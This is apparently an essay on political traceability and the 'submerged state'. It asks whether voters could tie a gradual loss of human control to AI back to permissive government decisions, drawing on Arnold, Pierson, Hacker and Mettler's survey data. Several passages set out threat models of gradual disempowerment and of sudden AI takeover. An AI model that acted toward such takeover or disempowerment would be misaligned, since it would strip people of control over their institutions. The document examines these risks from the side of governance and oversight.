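# Traceability and the Submerged State: Can Citizens Connect Lost Human Control to Government Decisions about AI?

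## How voters judge governments by results, and why AI raises a new question

In political science, traceability means how easily a citizen can follow an effect back to a government action and the politicians responsible for it. R. Douglas Arnold, who studied the US Congress, gave the term this meaning in 1990. Suzanne Mettler, another American political scientist, later coined the term "submerged state" for policies that work through the tax code or private organisations, so that the people who benefit do not see government in them. Both ideas matter for elections because voters can hardly reward or punish a government for something they do not know it did. Arnold and Mettler were writing about ordinary public policy, such as taxes and pensions. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises the further question of whether voters could tell which politicians had let it happen if AI systems slowly took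 over work and decisions that people now handle.

### Retrospective voting

Retrospective voting is voting for or against those in office according to how things have gone under them. The US midterm elections of November 2026 are an example. Annual inflation had risen to 3.7%, from 3% when Donald Trump began his second term, and his party lost both the House and the Senate. In an Associated Press survey of roughly 100,000 voters, about two-thirds said that Trump's policies had fuelled inflation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies, poll shows* (2026). Only about half of voters in the 2022 midterms had said this of Joe Biden's policies.

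Suppose one such voter sees higher prices at the grocery store and the gas station, which is where voters met inflation according to PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026). She thinks the rise is bad, blames it on Trump's tariffs and the war with Iran that he launched in February, and remembers that he had promised to bring prices down. So she votes for the Democrat. Moffett's *Identification of an Upper Bound for Retrospective Voting* calls these steps observation, evaluation, attribution and manifestation (the vote itself), terms it takes from the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra. A voter can fail at any step. Someone who notices the price rise but blames the supermarket has no reason to turn against the president, and someone who blames the president but sees no acceptable alternative on the ballot may still vote for his party.

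A voter can judge a government by its results without understanding monetary policy or trade law. She needs to know whether things have got better or worse, who has been in charge, and whether the person in charge had some hand in the result. Much of the appeal of retrospective voting as an account of democratic control comes from how little voters need to know, but the third of these can be hard to judge. Political scientists have found that the difficulty depends partly on how a country arranges its government. They use the phrase "clarity of responsibility" for how easily voters can tie an outcome to a particular politician. Responsibility is harder to see when, for example, national and regional governments both make economic policy and voters experience a single economy.

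Political scientists disagree about how well voters judge governments by results. In *Are Voters Competent?*, an interview for the Russell Sage Foundation's series on the 2012 election, Malhotra discussed a popular historian's claim that political scientists regard voters as rational. He answered by quoting his colleague Larry Bartels: "Well, no." Bartels and Christopher Achen later argued that voters' assessments reflect their moods, which depend heavily on events beyond any politician's control, such as droughts and global financial crises. In *Quality Control*, Hart and Matthews explain why the task is hard even for a conscientious voter. Someone who cares about food prices under her state's governor receives years of receipts and news stories. She has to combine them into one impression and decide whether it counts as good or bad performance, even though some of the price changes have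 causes the governor can't control.

If Achen and Bartels are right, voters punish governments without tracing their problems to government decisions, so a government would still have some reason to keep the public content. But these voters need something to be unhappy about, and an effect that nobody feels gives them no more reason to vote against the government than it gives careful voters.

The 2026 result is also uncertain evidence of retrospective voting. About 8 in 10 voters who said that Trump's policies had made the economy worse backed the Democratic candidate. That fits retrospective voting, but it would also fit if people who already disliked Trump blamed him for prices. Moffett cites several studies in which party loyalty influenced both how people saw events and whom they held responsible. Inflation is also among the easiest issues on which to judge a government, because voters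 saw prices every week and could blame specific decisions by the president, his tariffs and war.

About 6 in 10 midterm voters said AI would do more to hurt society than to help it, but only about a quarter called it a "crucial" factor in their vote, compared with about half for high prices. A likely reason is that people had already paid the higher prices but mostly still expected the harm from AI to come, though the figures alone are not enough to confirm this.

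### Policy feedback

Voters' reactions to a policy can also shape what governments do next. Policy feedback is the effect of an existing policy on later opinion, participation and voting. Campbell (2012), in *Policy Makes Mass Politics*, gives the example of Social Security, the US public pension. It gave older Americans money and free time, tied their well-being visibly to a government programme and gave interest groups a reason to organise them. They went from being the least politically active age group to the most active, and later defended the pension against threats. Policies can also reduce participation. Recipients of US cash welfare, whose benefits depended on caseworkers they saw as arbitrary, came to mistrust government in general and took less part in politics than their incomes would predict. Campbell counts the visibility and traceability of a benefit among the features that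 make feedback likely. People are less likely to defend or oppose a policy they do not notice.

### AI delegation and permissive decisions

AI delegation means giving an AI system a task or decision that a person used to handle. For example, a firm might let software choose which job applicants to interview, or a welfare office might let a model pick which claims to investigate. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observed in *Gradual Disempowerment* that automated systems already made some choices in product recommendation, trading and logistics, while individual people still guided most economic activity.

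Private firms do much of this delegating and seldom need a minister's approval. Government is involved when it acts, or chooses not to act, in a way that allows delegation to AI with few conditions. This can be called a permissive decision.

A statute is the most public of them. Suppose a legislature amends its benefits law to give an automated assessment the same legal force as an official's signature, without requiring any official to check it. The bill has a number and a list of who voted for it, and a claimant who loses her benefit could in principle find both.

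An agency purchase leaves a less visible record. A city's social services department might buy a system that ranks families by how urgently they need a visit, under a contract that doesn't require the seller to explain the rankings. Elected politicians may never have voted on the purchase. The record would be a procurement file, where a family that waits months for a visit would probably not think to look.

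The Los Angeles Times described the US boom in AI construction as one that Trump had "actively stoked" by refusing to codify more aggressive federal oversight. When a government chooses not to legislate, citizens have to trace an effect to something that did not happen, and there may be no date or vote to point to. In an AP poll of October 2026, two of the people reporters interviewed responded to this very differently, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, blamed the president's opposition to regulation for letting AI companies do as they liked. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, could picture self-driving trucks on the interstate taking his job, but he named no politician and said there was nothing he could do to control it: "It's going to evolve." Two interviews cannot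 show how common either view is, but they do show that the same absence of rules can look like a decision to one person and like something that just happens to another.

### Gradual loss of human control

Gradual loss of human control is a slow decline in people's influence over institutions as AI systems take over more tasks. In a sudden takeover, one or more AI systems seize power from people in an identifiable event. The gradual version needs no such event and no AI system that seeks power. Firms and public bodies keep handing over more tasks because AI is cheaper or faster and their competitors are doing the same. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could leave people unable to steer their economies or states, after a period of growth that hid the change.

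Whether that will happen is disputed. Even someone who thinks it unlikely can ask whether, if control slipped away through many small delegations, voters could connect the loss to the decisions that allowed it.

Americans, at least, seem to see keeping AI under human control as the government's job. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow 2026) reports that 8 in 10 adults want the US government to prioritise it, according to a poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research. In the same poll, 64% said that AI was developing too fast, 27% that the pace was about right and 8% that it was too slow. Voters might therefore hold politicians to this standard, but it is less clear what they would do if a government fell short of it. Although 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, few thought that either major party had an advantage on the issue, and a voter who wants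 to punish one party has to believe that another would do better. The poll also doesn't measure whether people would notice if the government slowly failed to keep AI under human control.

### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have come at traceability in several ways.

- **Theory** works out what would have to be true for a voter to trace an effect to a politician.
- **A survey** asks a sample of people what they have experienced, know or believe, for instance whether they have ever used a government programme.
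- **A survey experiment** gives randomly chosen groups of respondents different information and compares their answers, so that any difference beyond chance comes from the information.
- **A natural experiment** compares people whom some event or rule affected with similar people whom it passed by, where the split had nothing to do with their politics.
- **A case history** reconstructs a single episode from documents and testimony, to show how people did or did not find out who was responsible.

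Surveys are the most plentiful evidence, but people do not end up in government programmes at random. Campbell points out that pensioners and welfare recipients differed in many ways before either group received a payment, so the programmes may explain little of any gap in their political activity. Statistical controls can account only for measured differences. Answers about programmes that people used long ago also depend on unreliable memory.

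Experiments solve the problem of selection, but they don't always test whether voters can judge results unaided. Hart and Matthews searched the political science literature in 2022 and found only 34 published articles with experimental tests of retrospective voting, all but four of them from after 2010. In many of these, the researchers had done part of the voter's work in advance. Participants in one British study, for example, read that experts said the economy had deteriorated a lot and was doing considerably worse than most others. An experiment like this can only show what people do with a verdict once they have it. Hart and Matthews instead use a game in which the participant manages a factory. A new worker's output varies from week to week, and after sixteen weeks the manager must renew the worker's contract or hire a replacement, with a cash bonus that grows with production. In some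 versions, the output of co-workers makes the new worker's performance harder to judge. Participants must notice and weigh the evidence themselves, but the game is very different from an election.

Moffett's working paper uses the Covid-19 recession as a natural experiment to study elections for the heads of local union branches. Moffett chose these elections because they should be close to ideal for retrospective voting, since the job is narrow, members feel the results in their own working lives, and there are no political parties to bias their judgement. The paper compares branches of three unions in badly hit industries, such as hospitality and education, with branches of three unions in industries that were barely affected, such as mining and transport, before and after the shock. The recession cut the odds that a branch kept its leader by about 16%, which Moffett considers surprisingly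 little given how bad conditions were. If so, retrospective voting may be limited even where conditions favour it. But union leaders did not cause the pandemic, so the small effect might instead reflect members who correctly attributed the recession and saw good reason to keep their leaders.

Nearly all the direct tests of traceability concern ordinary public policy, and much of the work on policy feedback concerns social programmes in the United States and Europe. Applying these findings to AI is therefore an inference, and a reasonable one to the extent that the voter's task stays the same. The task does look similar, since voters would still have to notice an effect, judge it, find out who was responsible and vote. But most of the programmes in these studies pay people something and have a name and a budget. A government's decision to permit an AI activity may have neither, and the resulting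 loss of human control would be shared by everyone and perhaps not felt by anyone on a particular day.

In 2003 Congress added a prescription drug benefit to Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people, and had private insurers provide it. Its designers made the benefit as visible as they could, and older people liked it. To see whether the larger private role had changed people's attitudes, Kimberly Morgan and Campbell compared those who had joined the private plans with those who had not, before and after the change. They found no shift in views about government's responsibility for health insurance or about privatisation elsewhere. Campbell suggests that many of these people may not have noticed any change in the government's role.

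## The theory: what must hold before voters can trace an effect to a politician

If Campbell is right that many older Americans never noticed the change in Medicare, they had no reason to ask which politicians were responsible for it. Arnold's *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) explains when people do notice a change and ask who caused it. Arnold wanted to know why the US Congress sometimes favours small organised groups and at other times passes laws that serve the wider public at those groups' expense. His answer depends on what legislators expect voters to find out, so he also had to explain how voters find things out.

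### From an effect to a vote

Arnold describes four rules a voter might use. With the first two, she chooses either the party or the candidate whose positions she prefers. With the other two, she judges by results. Under the party performance rule, she asks whether conditions have got better or worse and votes for or against the party in power. Under the incumbent performance rule, she asks whether her own representative contributed to something that pleased or displeased her.

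Many of the voters who punished Republicans over prices in 2026 may have used the party performance rule. The incumbent performance rule is much harder to apply, because a voter must be able to perceive an effect, identify a government action as its cause, and see her representative's contribution to that action.

Suppose a mechanic loses her job when the military base where she works closes. She can't fail to notice the loss. The local paper reports that an act of Congress closed the base, and the voting record shows that her representative supported it. She now knows enough to vote against him for it. If Congress had instead told the defence department to save a certain sum, and officials there had picked the base, she would still have lost her job and could still blame the government. But her representative could truthfully say that he never voted to close the base, and he could even write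 to the department to protest the closure.

In *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993), an influential article on policy feedback, Paul Pierson groups these conditions into "visibility", which means noticing the effect, and "traceability", which covers the other two steps. Hamel (2024), in *Traceability and Mass Policy Feedback Effects*, adds that voters act on their beliefs about who is responsible, whether or not those beliefs are correct. A worker who thinks that a private firm created her job has no reason to thank the government, even if the government paid for the job. Hamel also points out that when leaders of both parties backed a policy, voters may know that government caused the effect and still have no party to reward or punish.

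Voters who cannot trace an effect may still punish the party in power, but Arnold doubts that this does much to discipline individual legislators. One member of Congress can barely change the party's record, so members who expect voters to judge the party will put their effort into looking good personally. Politicians also learn little from a general verdict. If voters remove a government over prices, nobody learns what they thought of its decisions about benefits software.

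### What makes an effect noticeable

Some effects are hard to miss, such as 10% inflation, losing one's job, paying a new tax or having one's student loans terminated, which are Arnold's examples, quoted by Hamel. Hamel contrasts these with a policy change that makes bread a few cents cheaper, which even people who buy bread all the time would probably not notice. They would probably not notice paying a few cents more either, although the total could be large. If 100 million households each bought two loaves a week and paid five cents extra per loaf, each would pay $5.20 more a year, and together they would pay $520 million more.

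Whether people notice a cost depends on more than its size. Wikisum's *Arnold*, a set of graduate students' notes that carries a warning about accuracy, mentions a proposed gasoline tax of 10 cents a gallon. The amount seems modest, but the proposal met fierce opposition. Part of the reason may be that drivers buy fuel often and see its price on large signs.

Timing and concentration also affect whether voters notice an effect. A loss that arrives all at once is easier to notice than the same loss in instalments. Similarly, Pierson argues that voters are less likely to notice benefits that reach many people now and then than benefits that reach a small group in a single package.

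People also notice more when they are in touch with others in the same position, which Arnold calls proximity. Pierson's examples are homeowners near a toxic dump and dairy farmers, who have neighbours or colleagues to talk to. People who lose disability payments usually have no such network. An unaffected group nearby can also give people some idea of what would have happened otherwise. If one of two neighbouring towns loses its bus service, its residents can compare their situation with the other town's. A gradual loss of human control could affect everybody at the same time, which would leave no unaffected group for comparison.

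Finally, people may learn about an effect from someone Arnold calls an instigator, such as Ralph Nader, the American consumer advocate who campaigned about unsafe products. An instigator can point out an effect that people had overlooked and tell them who caused it. Politicians' opponents often want to do this. According to Brookings (2013), negative messages have long been a staple of US election campaigns and have come to dominate other parts of political life, such as debates in Congress. But opponents have less reason to point out an effect when their own party supported the policy that caused it.

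None of these features depends on how important the policy is. Pierson cites the historian Paul Kennedy's argument that, during the wars between Britain and France from 1660 to 1815, Britain could raise more money than its more populous rival, with less public anger, partly because its taxes were harder to see. The British government relied heavily on duties on goods, which buyers paid as part of the price, while French taxpayers dealt with many tax farmers and collectors. Kennedy was interpreting the history of two very different countries, so we can't tell from his account how much the visibility of the taxes contributed.

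People have particular trouble noticing a benefit that a government failed to give them. In Arnold's account of US energy policy, Congress could at one stage have lowered prices by removing controls on oil and gas, but consumers did not notice the savings they missed. Later, when ending the controls would have raised prices in the short run, legislators worried a great deal about what consumers would notice.

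### The causal chain and its arithmetic

Many policies work in stages, and Arnold separates the early effects from the later ones. Suppose a government puts a tariff on imported steel. Domestic steelmakers sell more, and they know why. Carmakers then pay more for steel, raise their prices, sell fewer cars and perhaps lay off workers. A laid-off car worker would have to trace the layoff back through several firms to the tariff. Pierson makes the same point about trade policy. Producers see a direct link between tariffs and their profits, while consumers may dislike the prices they pay but rarely blame trade policy for them.

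The order of effects can decide whether a policy survives. In the late 1980s, Congress capped Medicare patients' out-of-pocket costs. Campbell explains that few patients ever ran up such large bills, and many of the better-off already had private insurance against them. But all patients could see the cost, because Congress raised monthly premiums and put a surtax on the richest 40% of older people. Older people lobbied against the law, and Congress repealed it. When Congress added the prescription drug benefit in 2003, it funded most of the program from general taxation and let patients benefit immediately.

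A small calculation shows why long chains are a problem. The percentages in this table are invented.

| | Job lost when a base closes | Higher hospital bill after Congress cuts payments to hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| People who notice the effect | 95% | 60% |
| Of those, people who connect it to a government action | 90% | 50% |
| Of those, people who know which politicians took part | 70% | 40% |
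| People who trace the effect all the way | about 60% | 12% |

The bottom row is the product of the other three. In the hospital case, roughly half of the people drop out at each link, so only about one in eight reaches the end. Adding links has a similar effect, even if each link is strong. If 90% of people get past every link, 73% complete a chain of three links, 53% a chain of six and 35% a chain of ten.

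Multiplying is correct here because each percentage refers to the people who got past the previous link. If the percentages described all voters, multiplying them would assume that success at one link is unrelated to success at the next. That is unlikely, since people who follow the news closely probably do better at every link. The share of all voters who could trace the hospital bill would then range from zero, if different people succeeded at different links, to 40%, if the same people succeeded every time. For the lost job, the range would be 55% to 70%.

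The calculation also leaves out instigators, who in real elections can give a voter the whole explanation in a single television advertisement, so she need not work backwards by herself. It doesn't account for the fact that some people who drop out of the chain reach a wrong conclusion, for example that the hospital is greedy or that an uninvolved governor is to blame. A politician could therefore lose votes over an effect that hardly anyone traces correctly.

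Halving any one of the percentages halves the result. A politician who wants to avoid blame can therefore choose whichever link is easiest to weaken.

### How politicians weaken the links

Weaver (1986) argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about getting credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. If a pension rises by $50 and later falls by $50, a politician who took part in both decisions should expect more anger than gratitude. Politicians' strategies therefore include keeping awkward questions off the agenda, finding a scapegoat and passing the decision to someone else. They may even give up power over a policy that could have earned them credit.

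Pierson's *Dismantling the Welfare State* (1994) studies how the Reagan and Thatcher governments tried to cut social programmes. Both faced the problem that Weaver describes. Besides compensating some of the losers or setting groups of beneficiaries against one another, they could make the cuts harder to see or trace. Pierson identifies tactics for obscuring each link in Arnold's chain.

A government can make the loss itself less noticeable by letting it build up slowly. Suppose a government freezes a benefit of $1,000 a month while prices rise by 3% a year. After one year, the benefit buys $29 less than before. After ten years, it has lost about a quarter of its value, though no minister has announced a cut. Pierson calls this decrementalism. A government can also let a benefit keep pace with prices but not with growing incomes, so that people gradually rely more on private provision.

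A government can hide the connection between a loss and a policy by imposing the cost on somebody else first. If it pays hospitals and doctors less, they may raise their charges, and patients will get the bill from them. Complicated rules can also hide the connection. Washington lobbyists spoke of the "Dan Rather test", named after a television news anchor: a reform was less likely to cause an outcry if reporters couldn't explain it in fifteen seconds.

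A government can also hide who made the decision. It can leave the cutting to local officials, or adopt a formula that reduces spending automatically each year without another vote. It can delay the cuts until people have forgotten the decision. Pierson found that delay worked especially well in housing. When the American and British governments built less public housing, existing tenants lost nothing. The people who lost out were those who might have moved into the unbuilt homes years later, and nobody could identify them.

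Arnold describes further methods that congressional leaders use to get difficult laws passed. Congress can delegate an unpleasant choice to the president or an agency, for example by ordering a general spending cut and leaving the president to divide it up. Members can work behind closed doors and avoid recorded votes. They can also put many measures into one large bill and forbid amendments, so that each member casts a single vote on all of them. A member who voted for a bill containing an unpopular tax rise can then say she did so to support veterans' hospitals.

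A combined effect is sometimes harder to trace to a politician than its parts are. In the 1960s, members of Congress voted separately on tax reductions and spending increases but not on the budget as a whole, so they could produce a deficit without voting for one. Something similar could happen if governments let AI systems take over tasks through hundreds of separate contracts and rule changes, since no legislator would have voted on the combined effect.

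Arnold stresses that hiding responsibility can serve the public. When a committee writes tax law in the open, lobbyists can watch which members defend their clients' tax breaks, while the average taxpayer isn't watching. Meeting in private and bundling the changes can protect legislators who want to end those breaks. Wikisum's notes list tax reform and the deregulation of oil and natural gas among the laws that needed such procedures. So even if an effect is hard to trace, that does not by itself show that politicians are doing something voters would dislike.

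The tactics have drawbacks for governments too. Slow cuts save little money at first, and a later government can reverse them. Handing decisions to local officials means losing control over what they do, and Pierson reports that Thatcher's government generally refused to do it. He found that both governments made large cuts only occasionally, when they managed to defuse the opposition. This fits the theory, but the evidence comes from two conservative governments in one decade. *Policy instruments and welfare state reform* (2018) suggests that the need to hide cuts varies by country. On its account, German and Finnish politicians might have chosen from a wider range of ways to cut welfare because they had less to fear from voters than politicians in Britain and Denmark.

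Traceability is hard to measure, as Pierson admits, and Arnold accepts that voters construct their causal chains in subjective ways. A researcher who looks only at the outcome can always claim that the chain was short when voters punished a government and long when they didn't. To test the theory, researchers have to classify policies by their design before looking at how people voted, as Hamel did with two New Deal jobs programmes that differed in who hired and paid the workers.

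### Tax cuts before an election, Medicaid rules after it

Pierson expects politicians who can choose the timing to put the benefits early and the costs late. The US budget law that Trump signed on July 4, 2025, is a recent case. Its new tax deductions for tips, overtime pay and older people applied to the whole of 2025, so many taxpayers could expect to see them in refunds in early 2026. The law also introduced work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Many adults under 65 would have to show that they spent 80 hours a month on work, study or volunteering, unless they were exempt.

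Congress gave the states until January 1, 2027, about eight weeks after the midterm elections, to apply the work requirements. A state could start sooner, and the health secretary could give a state that was trying to comply until the end of 2028. Under this timetable, most of the people who stood to lose their insurance because of the new rules would still have it when they voted in November 2026.

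The dates don't prove that Congress was trying to escape blame, because states needed time to build systems that could check people's hours, and a much earlier deadline might have caused chaos. Congress also didn't hide the decision. Both chambers recorded their votes, and no Democrat voted for the law, so anyone who knew the requirements came from that law could easily tell which party to blame.

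The difficulty is more likely to come earlier in the chain. Someone who fails to report her hours will hear from her state's Medicaid office. She may blame the office, its website or herself, and by then more than a year will have passed since the vote in Congress. Opponents can shorten this chain by warning people in advance, although they would be asking voters to react to a loss that most had not yet felt. Early tax cuts did not keep the Republicans from losing seats in 2026 either, though we cannot tell from the result whether they would have lost more without the cuts.

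### Policy drift

Each of these examples involved a decision, but Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, described changes that need no new decision. In policy drift, a policy's effects change because circumstances change while its rules stay the same. Hacker accepted that most American social programmes had survived the attacks that Pierson studied. But jobs had become less secure and families less stable, so the same programmes covered a shrinking share of the risks people faced.

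Health insurance is his main example. In 1974, Congress passed a law on workplace benefits containing a clause that hardly anyone noticed. It exempted health plans from state regulation if employers paid for them directly instead of buying insurance. At the time, insurers ran most plans, pooling workers from many firms, and states could regulate them. Because of the exemption, companies rushed to set up their own plans. When states later tried to extend coverage to more people, the clause got in their way. By then, employers only had to stop Congress from changing the law, which was fairly easy because the issue was complicated and the American system makes it hard to pass laws.

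Drift weakens all three of Arnold's links. Its effect builds slowly. As with any choice not to legislate, there may be no recent government action to find. And a legislator who helped keep a proposal from reaching a vote leaves much less of a record than one who voted against it. Hacker notes that drift tends to look natural or accidental because it happens largely outside policymakers' immediate control. Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver, spoke of AI in much the same way.

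Some drift is accidental. Hacker counts drift as political when people can see the gap between a policy's aims and its results, somebody proposes to close it, and others block the proposal. A citizen, or more realistically a journalist, can therefore look for evidence such as a bill that died in committee or a record of who lobbied against it.

Drift could weaken human control. Suppose a law gives anyone who loses a benefit the right to ask an official to reconsider. When the legislature passed the law, an official read the file and formed an opinion. Thirty years later, an AI system reads the file and recommends an answer, and the official confirms 200 recommendations a day. The right is still in the law, and no legislator voted to weaken it, but it now gives the claimant much less.

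Hacker, following the political scientist Kathleen Thelen, distinguishes drift from conversion, in which the people who run a policy use the freedom it already gives them to turn it to a different purpose. When an agency buys AI systems under its ordinary purchasing powers, that might be closer to conversion than to drift. There is then a decision to find, but an unelected official made it, and voters can't vote that official out.

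### Legislators who fear that someone might find out

Politicians cannot safely ignore every effect that few people trace. In Arnold's theory, legislators look ahead and consider both the voters who already follow an issue and those who know nothing about it but would be angry if somebody told them. Arnold calls the views of this second group potential preferences. A legislator has to estimate how many such people there are, how strongly they would feel, and how likely an instigator is to reach them. She may then vote as they would have wanted without their ever hearing about the issue.

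This argument can hold even when the chain is weak. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 12% of voters would trace a harmful vote to a representative if her opponent made an issue of it, and that a quarter of them would switch from her to the opponent. That would move 3% of the vote and change the margin by six points, so she would lose a race she had expected to win by four. Even a one-in-five chance that the opponent would find the harmful vote might make her reconsider casting it.

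A legislator's behaviour therefore depends on whether someone could trace an effect, even if nobody has. This makes published contracts and recorded votes valuable even though ordinary voters rarely look at them. It also makes public ignorance ambiguous. Voters may say nothing about a policy because legislators anticipated their anger and avoided causing it, or because the policy harms voters in ways they can't see. An experiment on legislators could help to distinguish these explanations.

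But fear of discovery depends on the same links. If there is no recorded vote, an opponent has nothing to put in an advertisement. A legislator who expects to win by 30 points can survive a six-point swing, and one who plans to retire before the effects appear has even less to worry about. Legislators also have to foresee a harm to fear being blamed for it. A member of Congress who votes to cut pensions knows roughly what pensioners will lose, but one who votes to let agencies rely on AI systems may have no idea whether this will reduce people's control over government in twenty years.

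## Surveys of people who use government programmes without knowing it

Politicians have little to fear from voters who do not think government played a part in what happened to them. In 2008, Cornell University interviewers surveyed about 1,400 Americans for Suzanne Mettler, who wanted to know how many people had received federal help without recognising it as such. Commentators have often quoted the results, sometimes incorrectly.

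### How the submerged state hides government

Someone who receives a monthly pension cheque from the US Treasury can see who sent it. In the submerged state, government instead helps people by lowering what they owe, either in tax or to a private organisation. Mettler's examples in *Invisibility and Policy Design* include the tax deduction for mortgage interest and the tax exemption for employer-provided health insurance. Subsidised student loans from private lenders are another example.

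Suppose a homeowner who already itemises her tax deductions pays $10,000 in mortgage interest and faces a tax rate of 22%. The deduction cuts her tax bill by $2,200. Collecting that money and posting her a cheque for it would cost the government the same, but she would know that she had received something. With the deduction, she sees only a smaller bill and may never work out what it would otherwise have been.

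A student with a subsidised loan notices the loan, but she deals with a bank and a college and may assume that the bank set the low interest rate. The tax exemption for employer-provided health insurance is probably the hardest of these programmes to notice. Workers pay no tax on the insurance their employer buys, they do not have to claim the exemption on any form, and their insurance card has a private company's name on it.

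Mettler and Koch (2012), in *Who Says They Have Ever Used A Government Social Program?*, put the cost of tax breaks for families and individuals at more than $1 trillion a year, or 7.4% of GDP, compared with about 5% for Social Security. The number of such tax breaks rose from 81 in 1981 to 151 in 2010.

Some people would object that letting you keep your own money is not giving you anything. Mettler answers that a general tax cut goes to everyone, while the mortgage deduction goes to homeowners and not to renters with the same income, because legislators decided that homeowners deserved special treatment. Mettler is right about the cost to the budget. But a homeowner who considers the deduction her own money, and so says she has never used a government programme, may know exactly where it comes from and disagree with Mettler about what counts as a programme.

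### Why organised interests notice

Mettler's *Reconstituting the Submerged State* (2010) argues that these policies made particular industries more profitable, and that the industries then built up their political strength and used it to resist change. When Barack Obama tried to reform taxation, student aid and health care, the industries knew what they could lose, while most of the public did not know what was at stake.

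Suppose the government subsidises student loans for 5 million borrowers through 20 banks, and the banks earn $50 a year on each loan. Each bank then makes $12.5 million a year from the policy and can easily afford a lobbyist to read every bill that affects it. A borrower might gain a few hundred dollars without knowing that the money comes from a government policy.

People may also be less likely to oppose a policy when they don't know how it works. Most of the large tax breaks favour people with high incomes. Washington Monthly cites an estimate by the Tax Policy Center, a research group, that abolishing all the tax breaks for individuals would raise taxes by $931 for the poorest fifth and by almost $280,000 for the richest 1%. *Policy Feedback and Tax Credits* (Laws, 2019) reports Mettler's finding that support for the mortgage deduction fell substantially among people on low and middle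 incomes once they learned that richer households gained the most from it.

### One question and a list of 21 programmes

Before asking about any particular programme, interviewers told respondents that some people say they have used a government social programme and others say they never have. They then asked, "have you ever used a government social program, or not?" Only 43% said yes, and 57% said no.

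Later, the interviewers asked about 21 federal programmes one by one and described any that a respondent hesitated over. Mettler and Koch classify 13 as direct, including Social Security, Medicare, unemployment insurance and food stamps. They classify the other eight as submerged, including student loans, tax credits and employers' health and retirement benefits. This time, 96% of respondents reported having used at least one programme, and the average respondent had used between four and five.

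The acknowledgement gap is the difference between the share of people who have used government programmes and the share who say they have. Here it was 53 percentage points.

The 96% figure is for all respondents, though summaries disagree about this. Mettler and her co-author John Sides used it that way in the New York Times article quoted in The Monkey Cage's *The 96 Percent* (2012). For respondents who first said they had not used a government programme, Mettler and Koch give 95% in their main text and chart but 96% in their introduction, probably because they confused it with the figure for everyone. Some summaries give 94%, which does not appear in the paper. The best figure for this group is 95%, although the difference is not important.

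Washington Monthly made a more serious mistake. The interviewers asked the general question only once, but the magazine reported that they asked it again after reading out the list, and that 96% then said yes. Because they didn't repeat the question, we can't know from the survey how many respondents would have changed their first answer after hearing the list.

The 96% also depends on which programmes are counted. Pew Research Center's *A Bipartisan Nation of Beneficiaries* (2012) reports a survey in which 55% of Americans had received benefits from at least one of the six best-known federal entitlement programmes. Mettler's longer list includes tax credits that a family might have claimed once, years earlier. The article claims that 96% of Americans "have relied on" federal help, but one reader fairly commented on the Monkey Cage page that receiving a benefit is not the same as relying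 on it.

### Which programmes people overlooked

Mettler then calculated how many users of each programme had said that they never used a government social programme. Good Authority's *The invisible American welfare state* (2011) reproduces her results for 19 programmes. The figure for employers' health insurance comes from Mettler and Koch, who rounded to whole numbers.

| Programme | How the help arrives | Users who said they had never used a government social programme |
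|---|---|---|
| Education savings accounts | Lower tax | 64.3% |
| Employer health insurance | Lower tax, through an employer | 64% |
| Mortgage interest deduction | Lower tax | 60.0% |
| Student loans | Cheaper loan | 53.3% |
| Earned Income Tax Credit | Tax refund | 47.1% |
| Social Security (retirement and survivors) | Government payment | 44.1% |
| Unemployment insurance | Government payment | 43.0% |
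| Medicare | Public insurance, sometimes through a private plan | 39.8% |
| Medicaid | Public insurance | 27.8% |
| Subsidised housing | Lower rent | 27.4% |
| Food stamps | Help with buying groceries | 25.4% |

For Social Security, Mettler and Koch give 45% in their text but 44% in their chart. The more precise figure is 44.1%, so the chart is correct.

Mettler and Koch think the differences depend on how much contact people have with government. People on food stamps must prove repeatedly that they are eligible, whereas pensioners qualify once. Franklin Roosevelt's officials also designed Social Security to look like private insurance by funding it from payroll taxes and tying it to past earnings. By 2010, about a quarter of Medicare patients were getting their benefits through a private insurer. Even food stamp recipients spend their benefits in ordinary shops, which may be one reason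 why a quarter of them said they had not used a government programme.

The percentages are easy to misread because the question was about government programmes in general. Someone who claimed the mortgage deduction may have said yes because of unemployment benefit they received years earlier. Food stamp recipients often received cash welfare or Medicaid too, which gave them several reasons to say yes. The 60.0% for the mortgage deduction is only three points higher than the 57% for all respondents.

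A clearer test is to compare people by the types of programme they had used. Mettler and Koch report, for example, that 35% of those who said no had used only submerged programmes, compared with 7% of those who said yes. Combining their figures with the split of 57% to 43% gives these approximate results:

| Programmes used | Share of all respondents | Share of this group who said no |
|---|---|---|
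| None of the 21 | 3% | 87% |
| Only submerged programmes | 23% | 87% |
| Only direct programmes | 9% | 46% |
| Both types | 64% | 46% |

People who had used only submerged programmes said no as often as people who had used nothing. Among those who had used direct programmes, having also used submerged ones made no difference to how often they said no. The top row is based on a few dozen people, and the four groups differ in other ways, such as income and age. Still, we would expect this pattern if most people did not count submerged programmes at all.

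The calculation also helps answer the objection that tax breaks are not really programmes. About a third of all respondents had used at least one direct programme and still said they had not used a government programme, so a large gap between actual and reported use remains even if tax breaks are excluded from Mettler's definition.

### Knowledge, ideology and views of who deserves help

People who have used a government programme might answer no in a survey for reasons unrelated to how the programme works. They might know little about politics, dislike government and not want to admit that they had used it, or think that social programmes are for people less deserving than themselves. Mettler and Koch tested these explanations against their own, which is that submerged programmes, unlike direct ones, do not make people aware of government.

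People who use tax breaks differ from people who use food stamps, for example in having higher incomes, so Mettler and Koch used a two-step method. They first predicted how many programmes of each type a person would have used from her income, education, age, race, ethnicity and sex. They then tested whether the predicted number was related to her answer, controlling for all of these characteristics except income.

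After controlling for knowledge, ideology and attitudes to welfare, each extra direct programme a person used multiplied the odds of saying yes by about 1.8, and each extra submerged programme roughly halved them. Someone with a 40% chance of saying yes would have a chance of about 55% with one more direct programme, and about 24% with one more submerged programme.

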